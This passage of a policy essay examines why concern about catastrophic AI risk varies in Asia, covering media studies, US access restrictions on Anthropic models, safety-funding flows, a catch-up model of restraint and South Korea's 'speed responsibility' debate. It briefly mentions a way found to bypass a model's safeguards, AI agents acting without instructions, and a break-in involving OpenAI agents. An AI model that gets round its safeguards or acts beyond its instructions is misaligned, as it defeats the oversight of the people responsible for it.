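North American journalists don't appear to write about existential threats more than anyone else, although they should if proximity to the leading AI labs were decisive. In a 2025 analysis of news coverage in 27 countries, grouped into six regions, European outlets put the most emphasis on existential threats, at 9.0%. Asian outlets put less emphasis on them, but the gap was at most nine percentage points. Such threats were a small part of the coverage in every region, so Asia differed from the rest of the world only in degree.

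*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) complicates this result. It used a language model to classify the harms described in 12,385 English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Coverage of AI safety, failures and limitations was most common in Israel (21.4% of articles) and the United States (20.0%). The American figure fits the argument from distance better than the European result does, but the category covers ordinary malfunctions as well as dangerous capabilities, so a story about a chatbot giving wrong answers counts the same as one about extinction. The United States had the lowest share of the six for malicious use, which includes cyberattacks and disinformation, at 31.1%, compared with 34.5% in India and 38.6% in Australia.

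Allaham and colleagues also found differences within the United States. When right-leaning outlets covered AI safety and failures, they concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control over civilisation. Left-leaning outlets wrote more about systems that lacked robustness or had weak safeguards. These outlets all publish in the country with the most frontier labs, so distance from the labs can't explain this difference.

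Britain is harder to explain. Its government hosted the first international AI safety summit in November 2023 and set up the first state AI safety institute when Google DeepMind was the only British company near the frontier. DeepMind is based in London, so a defender of the argument can say that Britain was never far away. But if Britain counts as close to a frontier lab, the sceptical British views that Field and colleagues report no longer support the argument, and their European evidence comes mostly from Germany. Another plausible explanation is that British officials had contacts that British academics lacked, but that would need its own evidence.

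Opinion surveys fit the argument even less well. In GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), 40% of Generation Z respondents in both the United States and India called the dangers of AI "very serious", as did 39% in Indonesia and 34% in Kenya. Only about 13% did in China, which was near the bottom along with Italy, Thailand and Japan. Yet Indonesia and Kenya have no frontier labs, while China has labs near the frontier, some of which do their own risk research. The low figures in both Italy and Japan are also hard to reconcile with the cultural explanation. Like the other pollsters, GlobeScan did not ask about catastrophe. Still, its survey suggests that if proximity affects concern, it does so mainly among specialists and officials rather than the public.

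### When access became the worry

In the first half of 2026, distance from the labs itself became a cause for alarm. In early April, Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos, a model for finding security flaws, which the company considered too dangerous for general release. On 2 June it added 150 organisations in industries such as power, healthcare and communications, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). These organisations were based in 15 countries. Business Today (2026) repeated a Financial Times list naming 14 of these countries, including India, Japan and South Korea but not Singapore.

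This access was narrower than what the British institute had with Fable. The partners used Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own software, which a power company can do without studying whether the model might escape its operators. The access still let engineers outside the United States see what the model could do. Business Today reported that Mythos had already found more than 10,000 critical flaws. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), a commentary published that month by the London think tank Chatham House, said that leaps in AI models were making middle powers anxious about their cybersecurity.

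Ten days after the expansion, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own employees. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The government's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and replied that the technique had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

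The Commerce Department lifted the controls about three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to security conditions. By then, a small group of American cybersecurity firms had regained access to Mythos 5, according to the German broadcaster DW. Foreign users had to wait longer. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) concludes that many countries can use frontier AI only as long as Washington allows it. The article describes governments that fear they will miss the benefits of advanced AI but still suffer its harms.

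Fear of AI's harms is separate from fear of being cut off from AI, and only the first has much to do with catastrophic risk. A minister who fears the harms wants to know what Mythos can do to a power grid, and may then ask what happens if nobody can stop such a system. One who fears being cut off wants a reliable supply of powerful AI, possibly from a domestic developer. Canadian coverage shows how easily the two fears can be confused. According to the headline of *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026), the ban put "control over AI" in the spotlight, but the control in question was Washington's power over who may use a model.

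The order therefore gave governments a reason to build their own expertise in testing and also a reason to develop models faster, which may have pushed them in opposite directions. The head of South Korea's AI safety institute told 김 in September that the country needed both frontier technology and the ability to evaluate it.

The effect of the order is hard to isolate because OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, less than six weeks after the order. A government that became more active in August could have been reacting to the restrictions, the break-in or both. Its documents may help to distinguish these causes. Fear of exclusion should lead to plans for domestic models and guaranteed access, while fear of the agents themselves should lead to plans for monitoring, incident reports and shutdown.

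### Predictions for the five countries

If concern depends on domestic labs, it should grow as a country's own models improve. It should be higher in China than in the other four, because China's labs are closest to the frontier, and South Korea should come next if its developers catch up. Engineers at those companies should become concerned first, followed by the officials who supervise them. Concern should stay fairly low in Singapore, which has no frontier lab. A break-in by American agents should have little lasting effect on concern anywhere in the region, because it doesn't bring any Asian lab closer to the frontier.

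If foreign models drive concern about catastrophic risk, that concern should rise in several countries within months of one another, whether or not they build advanced models. It should begin with cybersecurity agencies, banks and operators of essential services, and the first official documents should be mostly about attacks on software. Loss of control should enter the discussion later, through incidents in which AI agents acted without instructions. Singapore should be among the first to respond because it is a small state that runs much of its banking and government online. Officials who have tested a frontier model should be more worried than colleagues in the same country who have not.

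Japan is a useful test of this second version. Like South Korea, it has an AI safety institute and was reportedly among the countries with access to Mythos. If Japanese officials saw the same capabilities as their South Korean counterparts but remained much less concerned, exposure to foreign models could not be the whole explanation.

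## Where effective-altruist and longtermist money goes

Outside the frontier labs, much of the money for work on catastrophic AI risk has come from a small group of donors linked to effective altruism or to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. One structural explanation for the risk's low profile in Asia is that these donors spent enough in the United States and Britain for people to build careers working on it, but not enough in Asia.

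### From a course to a profession

The donors paid for every stage of that career: a course on AI safety, a few months on a fellowship with an experienced researcher, a place in a research group, and later teaching or mentoring newcomers. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made two grants totalling about $1.56 million to the London Initiative for Safe AI, one of them for a shared workspace. According to Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of its giving, Open Philanthropy also recommended about $1 million for ARENA, a course in the engineering skills needed for alignment research. Another British organisation, Pivotal Research, got about $866,000 for fellowships.

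Some of this money went to people who advise governments. Good Ventures' *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building (February 2025)* records $441,613 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, partly to prepare people for careers in the field. Open Philanthropy had already supported the centre in December 2021, almost two years before the British government set up its AI Safety Institute. The timing is consistent with donors having trained people whom officials later needed, but grant records can't show whom the officials listened to.

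American groups received similar support. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended $289,000 for the research training programme MATS, $783,000 for a centre that supports journalists covering AI, and $1,635,000 for the AI Policy Institute. Such grants can affect public debate as well as research, because journalists and advocates can reach people who don't read research papers.

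### Who pays

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, gives the following estimates for the largest funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Donors whom it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn |
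| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss non-profit |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Its large stake in OpenAI |

Including several smaller funders, the 2025 figures total about $550 million, more than 70% of it from Coefficient Giving. The total is rough because some money passes through two funders and the bulletin omits grants that Coefficient did not publish. Coefficient has acknowledged that it supplies a large share of the field's philanthropic money and that other donors could correct its blind spots.

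Coefficient finds most of its grantees through its own research rather than through applications. This probably favours groups its staff already know, and they are less likely to know a volunteer group in Osaka than a group in Berkeley. The Long-Term Future Fund suited newcomers better because it made small grants to individuals and new projects. It is closing after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, an average of about $43,000 each, according to EA Funds. Its successor started with about $1 million.

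### Estimating Asia's share

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists only one recipient recognisably based in East, South or Southeast Asia, the Singapore AI Safety Hub. The fund recommended $336,000 for the hub, about 1% of the $34.33 million total. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share of the round at 86%, and Asia's share of that AI funding is about 1.1%.

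The share depends on which grants count as reaching Asia. The Oxford China Policy Lab, which works on Chinese policy from Britain, got $719,000, more than twice as much as the Singapore hub. Including it brings the share to about 3%. FAR.AI, an American research organisation, opened an office in Singapore in July 2026, but grant databases list anything it spends there as American. Adding all $919,000 that FAR.AI got in the same round, most of which probably had nothing to do with Asia, would still leave the share below 6%.

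The 1% figure therefore describes one funder in one year, and that funder supplied only about 6% of the money in the bulletin's 2025 total. The funder's published list is also incomplete. A better estimate would require sorting Coefficient's 226 public grants from 2025 in the same way and tracing large awards, such as the $6.65 million over two years that Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* records for events and field-building. Even then, a low share would not prove that donors neglect Asia, because they may have received few or weak applications from there, and grant lists leave out rejected applicants.

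### Small groups after FTX

*State of the East and Southeast Asian EAcosystem* (Cuevas, 2023) gives the best picture of the region's effective altruism groups. It is a country-by-country list that organisers compiled around a conference in the Philippines. It covers all of effective altruism, not only AI safety, and omits India. Japan had about seven active core members and two part-time paid organisers. South Korea's group ran on a chat server and was translating an introductory handbook. Singapore had gone from a full-time organiser to volunteers, and its AI safety work was an interest group. Indonesia's group had about 40 members, up to a third of them interested in AI safety, and its lead organiser was a foreigner who expected to leave within a year.

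Such groups can easily collapse. Taiwan had regular reading groups in 2017, but they stopped after several leaders went abroad to study or work. Language also makes recruitment harder. The Japanese organisers reported that most people in Japan were uncomfortable discussing complex topics in English, the language of nearly all the field's courses and papers. Another challenge they named was the funding situation after the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become one of effective altruism's largest donors.

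The loss went beyond FTX's own grants. An organiser of a Brazilian student programme, who had talked to dozens of people running similar projects in poorer countries, wrote in 2023 that other grantmakers temporarily became slower and more cautious. Experimental projects probably suffered most, and many of the projects in new countries were experimental. Some organisers couldn't wait and had moved on by the time money returned.

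Groups outside the main centres also learn less from a rejection. *A Framework for Assessing the Potential of EA Development in Emerging Locations* quotes an organiser who was rejected for two kinds of grant and got no feedback until meeting an evaluator at an event overseas. An organiser in London or San Francisco might have had that conversation within a week.

### Does Japan need money or a plan?

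Esa Koskinen, in *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, makes the most detailed case that lack of money is holding back an Asian country's AI safety field. Koskinen is the volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo and describes the figures as estimates by an interested party. Koskinen estimates that the 2027 funding gap is about $2.1 million, excluding the government's safety institute, and that filling it would raise full-time posts from 2.5 to 44. That is about $51,000 per extra post, less than the $60,000 Koskinen estimates it costs to employ a mid-career researcher in Japan, so some of the posts would have to be junior or start partway through the year.

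According to the 2026 post, many researchers move to Japan, work independently for about six months, find no funding and give up AI safety. Koskinen knows about a dozen of them and thinks the true number is two to four times higher. People close to Koskinen submitted 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026, and only tiny ones for venue fees succeeded.

A research engineer at a Tokyo company, which is building a test environment for frontier models under contract with the safety institute and the Cabinet Office, replied that money is only part of the problem. The engineer argued that a country first needs to choose a research problem that suits it, and funding will follow. The engineer cited Singapore, which concentrated on verifying AI systems, and the Philippines, where independent groups concentrated on technical questions in AI governance, and said Japan had made no comparable choice.

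The two disagree first about whether there is enough good work to fund. Koskinen points to Shiba AI Lab, which has about 35 researchers and almost no budget but has presented work at leading machine-learning conferences. About 25 more people do independent research. This is good evidence that people in Japan want to do the work, but not that they agree on what Japan should contribute. If the full $2.1 million did not arrive, Koskinen would cut the two research grants first and spread the rest over several approaches. The engineer could reasonably take that as a sign the plan lacks a central research aim.

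They also explain failed applications differently. Koskinen lists the time required (a grant from a Western funder can take 50 to 200 hours of work), poor odds, unfamiliarity with funders, unclear research plans, and visa, tax or banking rules that stop some people from receiving foreign money. Of these, only unclear research plans clearly support the engineer's explanation. A Japanese non-profit could help with the others by applying to foreign donors and passing the money on. In Koskinen's example, 20 people who each approach five funders write 100 applications. With the non-profit, they would write 20 applications to it, and it would write five to the funders. The plan is sensible, but it also suggests that larger budgets at American foundations would do little on their own.

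Talent is harder to judge. Koskinen has spoken to dozens of people in the field who would rather live in Japan than in the United States or Britain if they saw a realistic way to get paid. The engineer thinks that good researchers won't move without interesting problems and a clear career, and that no Asian middle power can match American salaries. Both could be right, since a young researcher may accept lower pay for two years in Tokyo, while someone with an offer from a frontier lab needs a stronger reason to move. But most of the evidence about people leaving concerns foreigners, so it reveals little about whether Japanese researchers would study catastrophic risk if paid to.

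The Japanese institute is the engineer's best example. Its latest supplementary budget was ¥8.8 billion (about $56 million), more than 25 times the gap Koskinen describes. Yet Koskinen reports that it has no grant programme and that groups working on extinction risk receive none of the money. Koskinen attributes this to the institute's mandate, its reporting rules and its staff on loan from companies and ministries. The engineer complains that outsiders cannot tell which research problems the institute cares about. Neither of them identifies a shortage of money as the main problem inside government.

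They even disagree about how aware the public is. Koskinen says that Japanese politicians and the public have hardly heard of existential risks from AI and that officials lack material in Japanese. The engineer points out that a major newspaper put the Hugging Face incident on its front page and concludes that people now know the basics, but one front-page story is weak evidence that politicians do.

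Koskinen has the stronger argument about the volunteer groups, because choosing a research direction takes time that people with other jobs don't have. The engineer's favourite example also supports Koskinen's argument, since the Singapore hub had philanthropic money when it was developing its verification work. The engineer is more persuasive about government.

### Hubs, conferences and a new $10 million

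The Singapore AI Safety Hub has grown from a local meeting place into an organisation that recruits specialists in AI agents and frontier-model testing. It has built a prototype for inference verification, which checks what AI hardware is running when it answers requests. A research group it incubated published an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The hub's 2025 grant was modest but not unusually small for this kind of organisation; Open Philanthropy gave a comparable hub in Toronto about $250,000.

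AI Safety Asia, a non-profit that started in 2024, works more with officials. Its early budget was tiny, with one project needing about $120,000 for a year, including two salaries. For India's AI summit in February 2026, it sought $60,000 to hold a 55-minute ministerial session on how governments could respond together to an AI crisis, followed by private calls with interested governments. Its examples of a crisis were deepfake fraud, AI-assisted cyberattacks and disruption of critical infrastructure.

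That request was about reducing "the risks of AI adoption", but the organisation's entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide says that safe AI in Asia will help mitigate catastrophic risks. AI Safety Asia used the milder wording on Manifund, a platform for AI safety donors, perhaps because its project was for ministers. If grantees simply adopted the language that donors like, the stronger wording should have appeared there. Two texts can't settle the matter, but they show that a group may choose its words for an audience other than its funders.

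In 2026 the Astralis Foundation, working with Macroscopic Ventures, offered about $10 million for projects on how middle powers can make AI safer. Its call for applications, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, was open to researchers, writers, builders and people who organise meetings until 23 October. Most grants would be between $100,000 and $2 million, and a $2 million grant would nearly cover the funding gap Koskinen identifies for the whole of Japan. The first application should take less than an hour for anyone who already has an idea, which removes one of the obstacles Koskinen describes.

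The call favours some countries and subjects over others. Astralis says that AI will probably be safer if more democratic countries shape it. Of the ten middle powers it gives as examples, only Japan, South Korea and Singapore are in Asia. India is not listed, but Astralis says the list isn't fixed, so an Indian group could still apply. The call also emphasises what states can do with their chips, capital and diplomacy, so it might be a poor fit for an independent researcher studying how models deceive their operators. Astralis openly uses the catastrophic-risk framing, including human extinction, and one of its funding themes is helping middle powers recognise what is at stake, so some of its money is meant to raise concern.

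### Does money create concern?

A link between grants and concern could arise in three ways, and the order of events should help to distinguish them.

| Possible role of money | Expected order of events | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| It creates concern | Grants arrive, recipients begin to study loss of control, and officials later hire or cite them | Officials act first, or countries without grants change just as much |
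| It follows concern | An incident or government initiative comes first, then donors arrive | Grants come years before officials show any interest |
| It changes only vocabulary | Proposals and mission statements change, but research and hiring do not | Recipients produce tests or research that they did not do before |

South Korea does not fit the first possibility well. Its effective altruism group was very small in 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list contains no recognisably South Korean organisation. Yet an official from the country's safety institute says that every six months it evaluates the performance and safety of the models in a national development competition. These tests may not address catastrophic risk, but they show that a government can build technical capacity with little visible help from these donors. Japan's institute also grew without a large philanthropic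 field around it.

In Singapore, the government and donors acted at about the same time. Officials convened the first Singapore Consensus conference in April 2025, and the hub's grant came from a funding round that year. AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance* (2025) describes a public competition, also opened that April, that offered up to S$1.2 million per proposal, more than twice the hub's grant. *Singapore invests over S$1 billion in national AI research and development plan* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, shows that the state's overall AI research budget is far larger. Philanthropy probably let the hub do work it otherwise could not have done, which counts against the idea that money changes only how researchers describe their work. But there is no sign that philanthropy caused the government's interest.

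The closest match to the first sequence is in the Philippines, outside the five countries. Safe AI Philippines, a group that trains people in AI governance, taught a legislative researcher who then put the phrase "catastrophic risks of AI" into a House resolution, reportedly its first appearance in the congressional record. On 13 July 2026, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, the group advised a House working group on an AI bill. The training came before the official wording, and the group's influence did not depend on OpenAI's disclosure. But it isn't clear who paid for the course, and a resolution is much weaker than a law or a budget. Most Filipinos are Christians, so a defender of the cultural explanation could also cite this case.

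The new grants from Astralis will not by themselves show whether money creates concern about catastrophic AI risk, because they will go to countries where the incidents of July 2026 had already attracted attention. A fairer test would follow applicants who narrowly won money and applicants who narrowly missed it for a few years. If money creates concern, the winners should do more research on loss of control and have more contact with officials. If the unsuccessful applicants do nearly as much, donors were mostly finding people who were already worried.

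## The economics of catching up

Distance from the labs and a shortage of grants could explain why few people in Asia study catastrophic AI risk, but not why a minister who believes the warnings might still refuse to slow AI development at home. Scholars of late development, who study how countries industrialise after others have, offer a reason for that refusal.

### Latecomers and the state

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) that latecomers industrialize differently from the first industrial country. They can borrow technology that others took decades to invent, so they may grow faster once they start. But modern industry needs large investments all at once, and private investors in a poor country can rarely make them. Big banks supplied the money in nineteenth-century Germany, and the state supplied it in Russia,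 which was further behind.

The political scientist Chalmers Johnson described a later case, Japan, in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982). Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) picked industries to promote and steered credit, foreign currency and licences for foreign technology towards them. Johnson called such a government a developmental state, in contrast to a regulatory state such as the United States, which mostly sets the rules of competition and lets markets decide which industries grow. An official whose job is to build an industry has reason to treat its dangers as problems to manage while it grows.

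Ha Jung-woo, the standing vice chairman of South Korea's national AI strategy council, made a similar argument in September 2026. He said that no country except the United States and China could compete in AI by leaving it to private firms. According to *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"* (안, 2026), Ha wanted the state to provide laws, institutions and money while companies invested in research. The state would withdraw once users were willing to pay for the services. He thought the decisive period would last until at least 2030.

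Gerschenkron's advantage of coming late depends on access to the leaders' technology. In AI, a follower can use published research and open-weight models, which anyone may download. *南韓裴景勳副總理：Dokpamo計畫持續推動 並挑戰國家級前沿AI* (吳, 2026) reports that South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, admitted that many workplaces there run Chinese open-weight models. If the leaders stop sharing, or an international rule caps what followers may build, the borrowing ends before followers have caught up.

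### A model of restraint

The catch-up logic can be written as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the probability of an AI catastrophe over the next decade if nobody slows down, and *D* what a country would lose in one. Let *s* be the country's share of the world's frontier development, and *G* the growth it gives up by slowing. Assume that a country that slows down removes a part of the risk equal to its share. Slowing down alone is then worthwhile only if

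*s* × *p* × *D* > *G*

Two governments can agree about *p* and *D* and still choose differently, because *s* differs.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader does 60% of the world's frontier development and a follower does 2%. Both believe that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and that it would cost each of them 1,000% of a year's national income. Slowing down would cost each of them 10% of a year's income.

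- For the leader, the avoided loss is 0.60 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 30, which is more than 10, so it should slow down.
- For the follower, it is 0.02 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 1, which is less than 10, so it should not.

With these numbers, the leader should slow down if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above about 1.7%, while the follower should do so only if it thinks the chance is above 50%. If both hold the same estimate somewhere between those figures, they will choose opposite policies, and an observer would be wrong to conclude from the follower's policy that its officials dismiss the risk.

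We can use the same numbers to compare what each country gains under different rules. The last row of the table assumes a freeze that stops the follower from ever closing the gap. Permanent dependence on foreign AI then raises the follower's cost from 10 to 35, which is another invented figure.

| Rule | Leader's net gain | Follower's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the leader slows down | 20 | 30 |
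| Only the follower slows down | 1 | −9 |
| Both slow down, and the follower can still catch up later | 21 | 21 |
| Both freeze at their present levels | 21 | −4 |

A follower's small share gives it a reason not to slow down alone, but as the third row shows, it would benefit from a rule that bound everyone, because the leader's restraint would protect it too. A government that accepts the danger and still rejects a common rule must therefore have another reason. It may expect the leaders to cheat or think the rule would make the gap permanent.

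A country's share of the risk is hard to measure. South Korea had eight "notable" AI models in 2025, the third most of any country, according to a Stanford count that 吳 cites, but a notable model may be well behind the frontier. The most capable models probably create most of the new danger, so a follower's share of the risk would be smaller than its share of models or spending. But a follower that lets anyone download a fairly capable model may add more to the risk of misuse than its size suggests.

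### Which rules followers should want

A follower that reasons this way should support some safety measures and oppose others. It should favour rules that bind the most capable developers, since these reduce its risk and give it time to catch up. It should also favour cheap protection against other countries' models, such as independent testing and access to the leading labs' safety research. It should oppose limits on its own models and any agreement that preserves the leaders' current advantage. The cultural explanation does not predict this split, because people who find it hard to imagine AI escaping human control should see little point in restricting anyone's models, including American ones.

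Followers also have grounds to suspect that a slowdown would turn into a freeze. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for the race to slow down. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported critics' fears that a slowdown could consolidate the frontier labs' power just as many others were trying to catch up. Those critics were concerned about smaller companies, but a country trying to catch up could make the same complaint. Amodei's motives matter less here than they may seem to, because in the model a leader could propose the freeze in the last row whether it sincerely fears catastrophe or only wants to keep its lead.

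### The seminar in Seoul

Four days after Amodei's essay, Bae responded in a social media post. According to the news site iNews24, Bae took the debate seriously and listed dangers the country had to prepare for, including the unpredictable risks of high-impact AI. But he wrote that South Korea had no room to slow down. He said adjusting speed was an entirely different matter for a country that is catching up and still has to create new markets than for one already ahead. He proposed "speed responsibility" instead of speed control, which meant accelerating research and industrial use while fitting brakes that work.

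On 1 October 2026, South Korea's national AI strategy council, which President Lee Jae Myung heads, held a seminar in Seoul on calls to slow AI development. About 70 people attended, including council members and officials from the science ministry, the privacy regulator and the country's AI safety institute. *국가AI전략위, AI 개발 속도 논의…'속도 책임론' 강조* (김, 2026) describes "speed responsibility" as the council's own policy direction. Under this approach, South Korea would keep developing AI to narrow the gap while acquiring the technology and institutions to evaluate models and control them when something goes wrong.

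Kim Sung-hoon, the chief executive of Upstage, a South Korean developer of language models, said that AI was moving beyond superintelligence towards systems that evolve by themselves. He argued that if South Korea slowed down, its gap with the global technology giants would become fixed and its dependence on them would deepen. In the fuller quotation in iNews24, he said that South Korea should first secure technology at the level of self-evolution, and only then consider pacing, including safeguards in line with global trends. 김's summary gives a milder position, in which the technology and the safeguards advance together.

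Kim Sung-hoon's company would lose business in a slowdown, so his view of the national interest is not neutral. His argument is still useful because he expects much the same self-improving AI that worried most of Field and colleagues' interviewees. He concludes that South Korea must get there too. He and Amodei may agree about what is coming, even though they disagree about what their own side should do.

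Other speakers were more worried about control:

- Lee Won-tae, who chairs the council's special committee on security, compared the strategies of major countries and said that South Korea needed frontier capability and safety capability quickly, and together.
- Choi Dae-seon, who directs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, said that existing rules sort risks by area of use or by computing power. He did not think they could cope with models that were becoming more general and harder to predict.
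- Lee Han-ul, a vice president of the security company AIM Intelligence, wanted South Korea to be able to evaluate and control models independently while working with other countries.

The head of the AI safety institute, Kim Myung-joo, and the chief executive of another AI company, 42Maru, joined the discussion that followed.

Ha conceded that advances in AI had increased the danger, but said that the important thing was to find a way to become a leader with powerful capabilities (박, 2026, *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안*). He said that safe frontier capability was a necessity for a country that wanted to be among the top three in AI. His goal thus included safety, but as a property of models that he thought South Korea should build in any case.

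What happened at the seminar partly matched the model's prediction. The speakers supported testing, control and international cooperation, and those from industry opposed a slowdown at home. In the press accounts, however, nobody urges American companies to slow down, although in the model a follower should like that outcome best. One possible reason is that South Korea sells memory chips for the data centres where those companies train their AI systems, so an American slowdown would reduce its exports, a loss the simple model leaves out. South Korean officials may also have seen little point in asking them to slow down.

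The fear of dependence predates the September debate. At a council seminar on 20 July, Lee Ki-min of the science university KAIST said that if South Korea gave up developing models to concentrate on memory chips, a change in export rules would leave it dependent on foreign technology. He cited the US restrictions on Anthropic's models (안, 2026, *메모리만으론 AI 3강 어렵다…풀스택 자생력 갖춰야*). OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in the next day, so the break-in can't have prompted his warning. On 31 August, Ha drew the same lesson from the same restrictions (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). By the time American executives asked the world to slow down, South Korean officials had a recent example of losing access to a model they did not control, which probably made staying behind look worse.

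### Older quarrels about other countries' leads

Governments of poorer countries have made similar arguments about other technologies. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised as nuclear powers only the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967. India called the treaty discriminatory and refused to sign it. Indian leaders knew nuclear weapons were dangerous, and Jawaharlal Nehru had called for a halt to testing in 1954. But they objected to a treaty that put firm limits on newcomers and only vague ones on the existing powers. India tested its own device in 1974.

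The economist Ha-Joon Chang made the argument about industry in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002). He wrote that Britain and the United States protected their young industries with tariffs and, once rich, pressed poorer countries not to do the same.

The treaty to protect the ozone layer had a better outcome. The 1987 Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, but China and India still stayed out. In 1990 governments agreed to create a fund to help pay for substitutes, and both countries joined within two years. In the model, such a payment lowers *G*. If the catch-up logic is right, an offer of computing power or access to models should persuade some countries that further evidence of danger would not. India made wider access to AI resources a theme of the summit it hosted in February 2026, which suggests that it would at least consider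 such an offer.

China has made the most prominent complaint about other countries' leads in AI. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. When the American executives called for a slowdown in 2026, Beijing said they were fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. But China is in second place and does a large share of frontier development, so the argument about countries with a small share hardly applies to it. Amodei's essay was also a more direct cause of China's complaint, because it described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world.

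### Where the logic is weak

A catastrophe would kill people in the follower's country too. The model includes this loss, since *D* is the same for both countries, but ten years' income seems too low a value for national survival. If the loss were worth a hundred years' income, the follower's avoided loss would rise from 1 to 10, which equals the cost of slowing down. A government that valued survival more than that should slow down even if nobody else did. The catch-up argument is therefore strongest for large but recoverable disasters and weakest for extinction.

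The desire to catch up also explains why a government refuses a rule better than it explains why a government says nothing. Small island states produce a tiny share of the world's greenhouse gases and are among the most vocal advocates of cutting them, because they can't solve the problem alone. A country behind in AI that feared loss of control should likewise press the leading countries to act. It might keep quiet because it needs their chips and models, or because alarm abroad would lead to demands for restrictions at home. The comparison is a little unfair, since island states have no large oil industry to protect. Still, most Asian governments said very little about loss of control before 2026, and a wish to catch up doesn't explain that on its own.

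Much safety work hardly slows development. To test foreign models for dangerous capabilities, a government has to pay for staff and computing time, but no domestic company has to delay anything. If a country that is catching up neglects even this, it must have another reason, such as a lack of access, money or interest. Three days before the seminar, ZDNet Korea reported in a headline that South Korea had six people evaluating AI safety, a number that is hard to blame on a fear of slowing development. Tests of a country's own models are different, because a failed test matters only if it can delay a release. The seminar's participants discussed how to ensure safety while reducing the burden on companies, but applying "speed responsibility" to domestic models would mean accepting some delays.

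Leaders also resist slowing down. President Trump rejected a slowdown because it would let China catch up, and said of the American lead, "I want to keep it that way". In a column on the September debate, Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University noted that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also opposed a coordinated slowdown or doubted that it made sense. The model can accommodate Trump's objection. If a rival makes up for 80% of whatever the leader holds back, the leader's avoided loss falls from 30 to 6. That is less than the cost of 10, so the leader should press on as well.

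So opposition to restrictions is poor evidence of a specifically Asian attitude, but the American and South Korean objections have different remedies. A verified agreement that also bound China would resolve much of Trump's objection, but it would resolve Bae's only if it left South Korea room to catch up.

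## What middle powers gain from frontier AI safety

The wish to catch up can explain why a government refuses to slow down its own developers. But in September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries that don't build the most capable models, including Singapore and Kazakhstan, asked for mandatory tests of those models before release. They may have feared a catastrophe, and they may also have seen that safety is one of the few parts of frontier AI where a country can have influence without a frontier lab.

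### What a country can get in return

International rules on AI will affect countries that had no part in writing them, and joining early is an easy way to influence the wording. A country that helps design a test can ask for one that works in Malay or Tamil and that its own small developers can afford. International bodies are also easier to join in this field than in most. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) had ten founding members, including Kenya and Singapore as well as the United States and Britain. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) recommends small coalitions whose members contribute different strengths, and regards full independence in AI as unattainable.

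Some middle powers already have a say in international discussions of frontier AI. Japan belongs to the G7, whose digital ministers discussed the security of frontier AI on 20 October 2026. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that the chair's statement left open the creation of a specialist high-level group. South Korea and Singapore are outside the G7, so they have more to gain from a new body.

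Safety work can also bring access to models. A lab is unlikely to give an unreleased model to a ministry that lacks secure computers and staff who can test it, so a government has to build that capacity first. Winter-Levy and colleagues expect that if AI improves fast and cheaper alternatives fall far behind, Washington will sharply restrict public access to the best systems, and allies will lobby for a special tier of access, above all for government agencies. A safety institute would be an obvious candidate for that tier. South Korean officials, who want to evaluate other countries' models, could argue for access on that basis.

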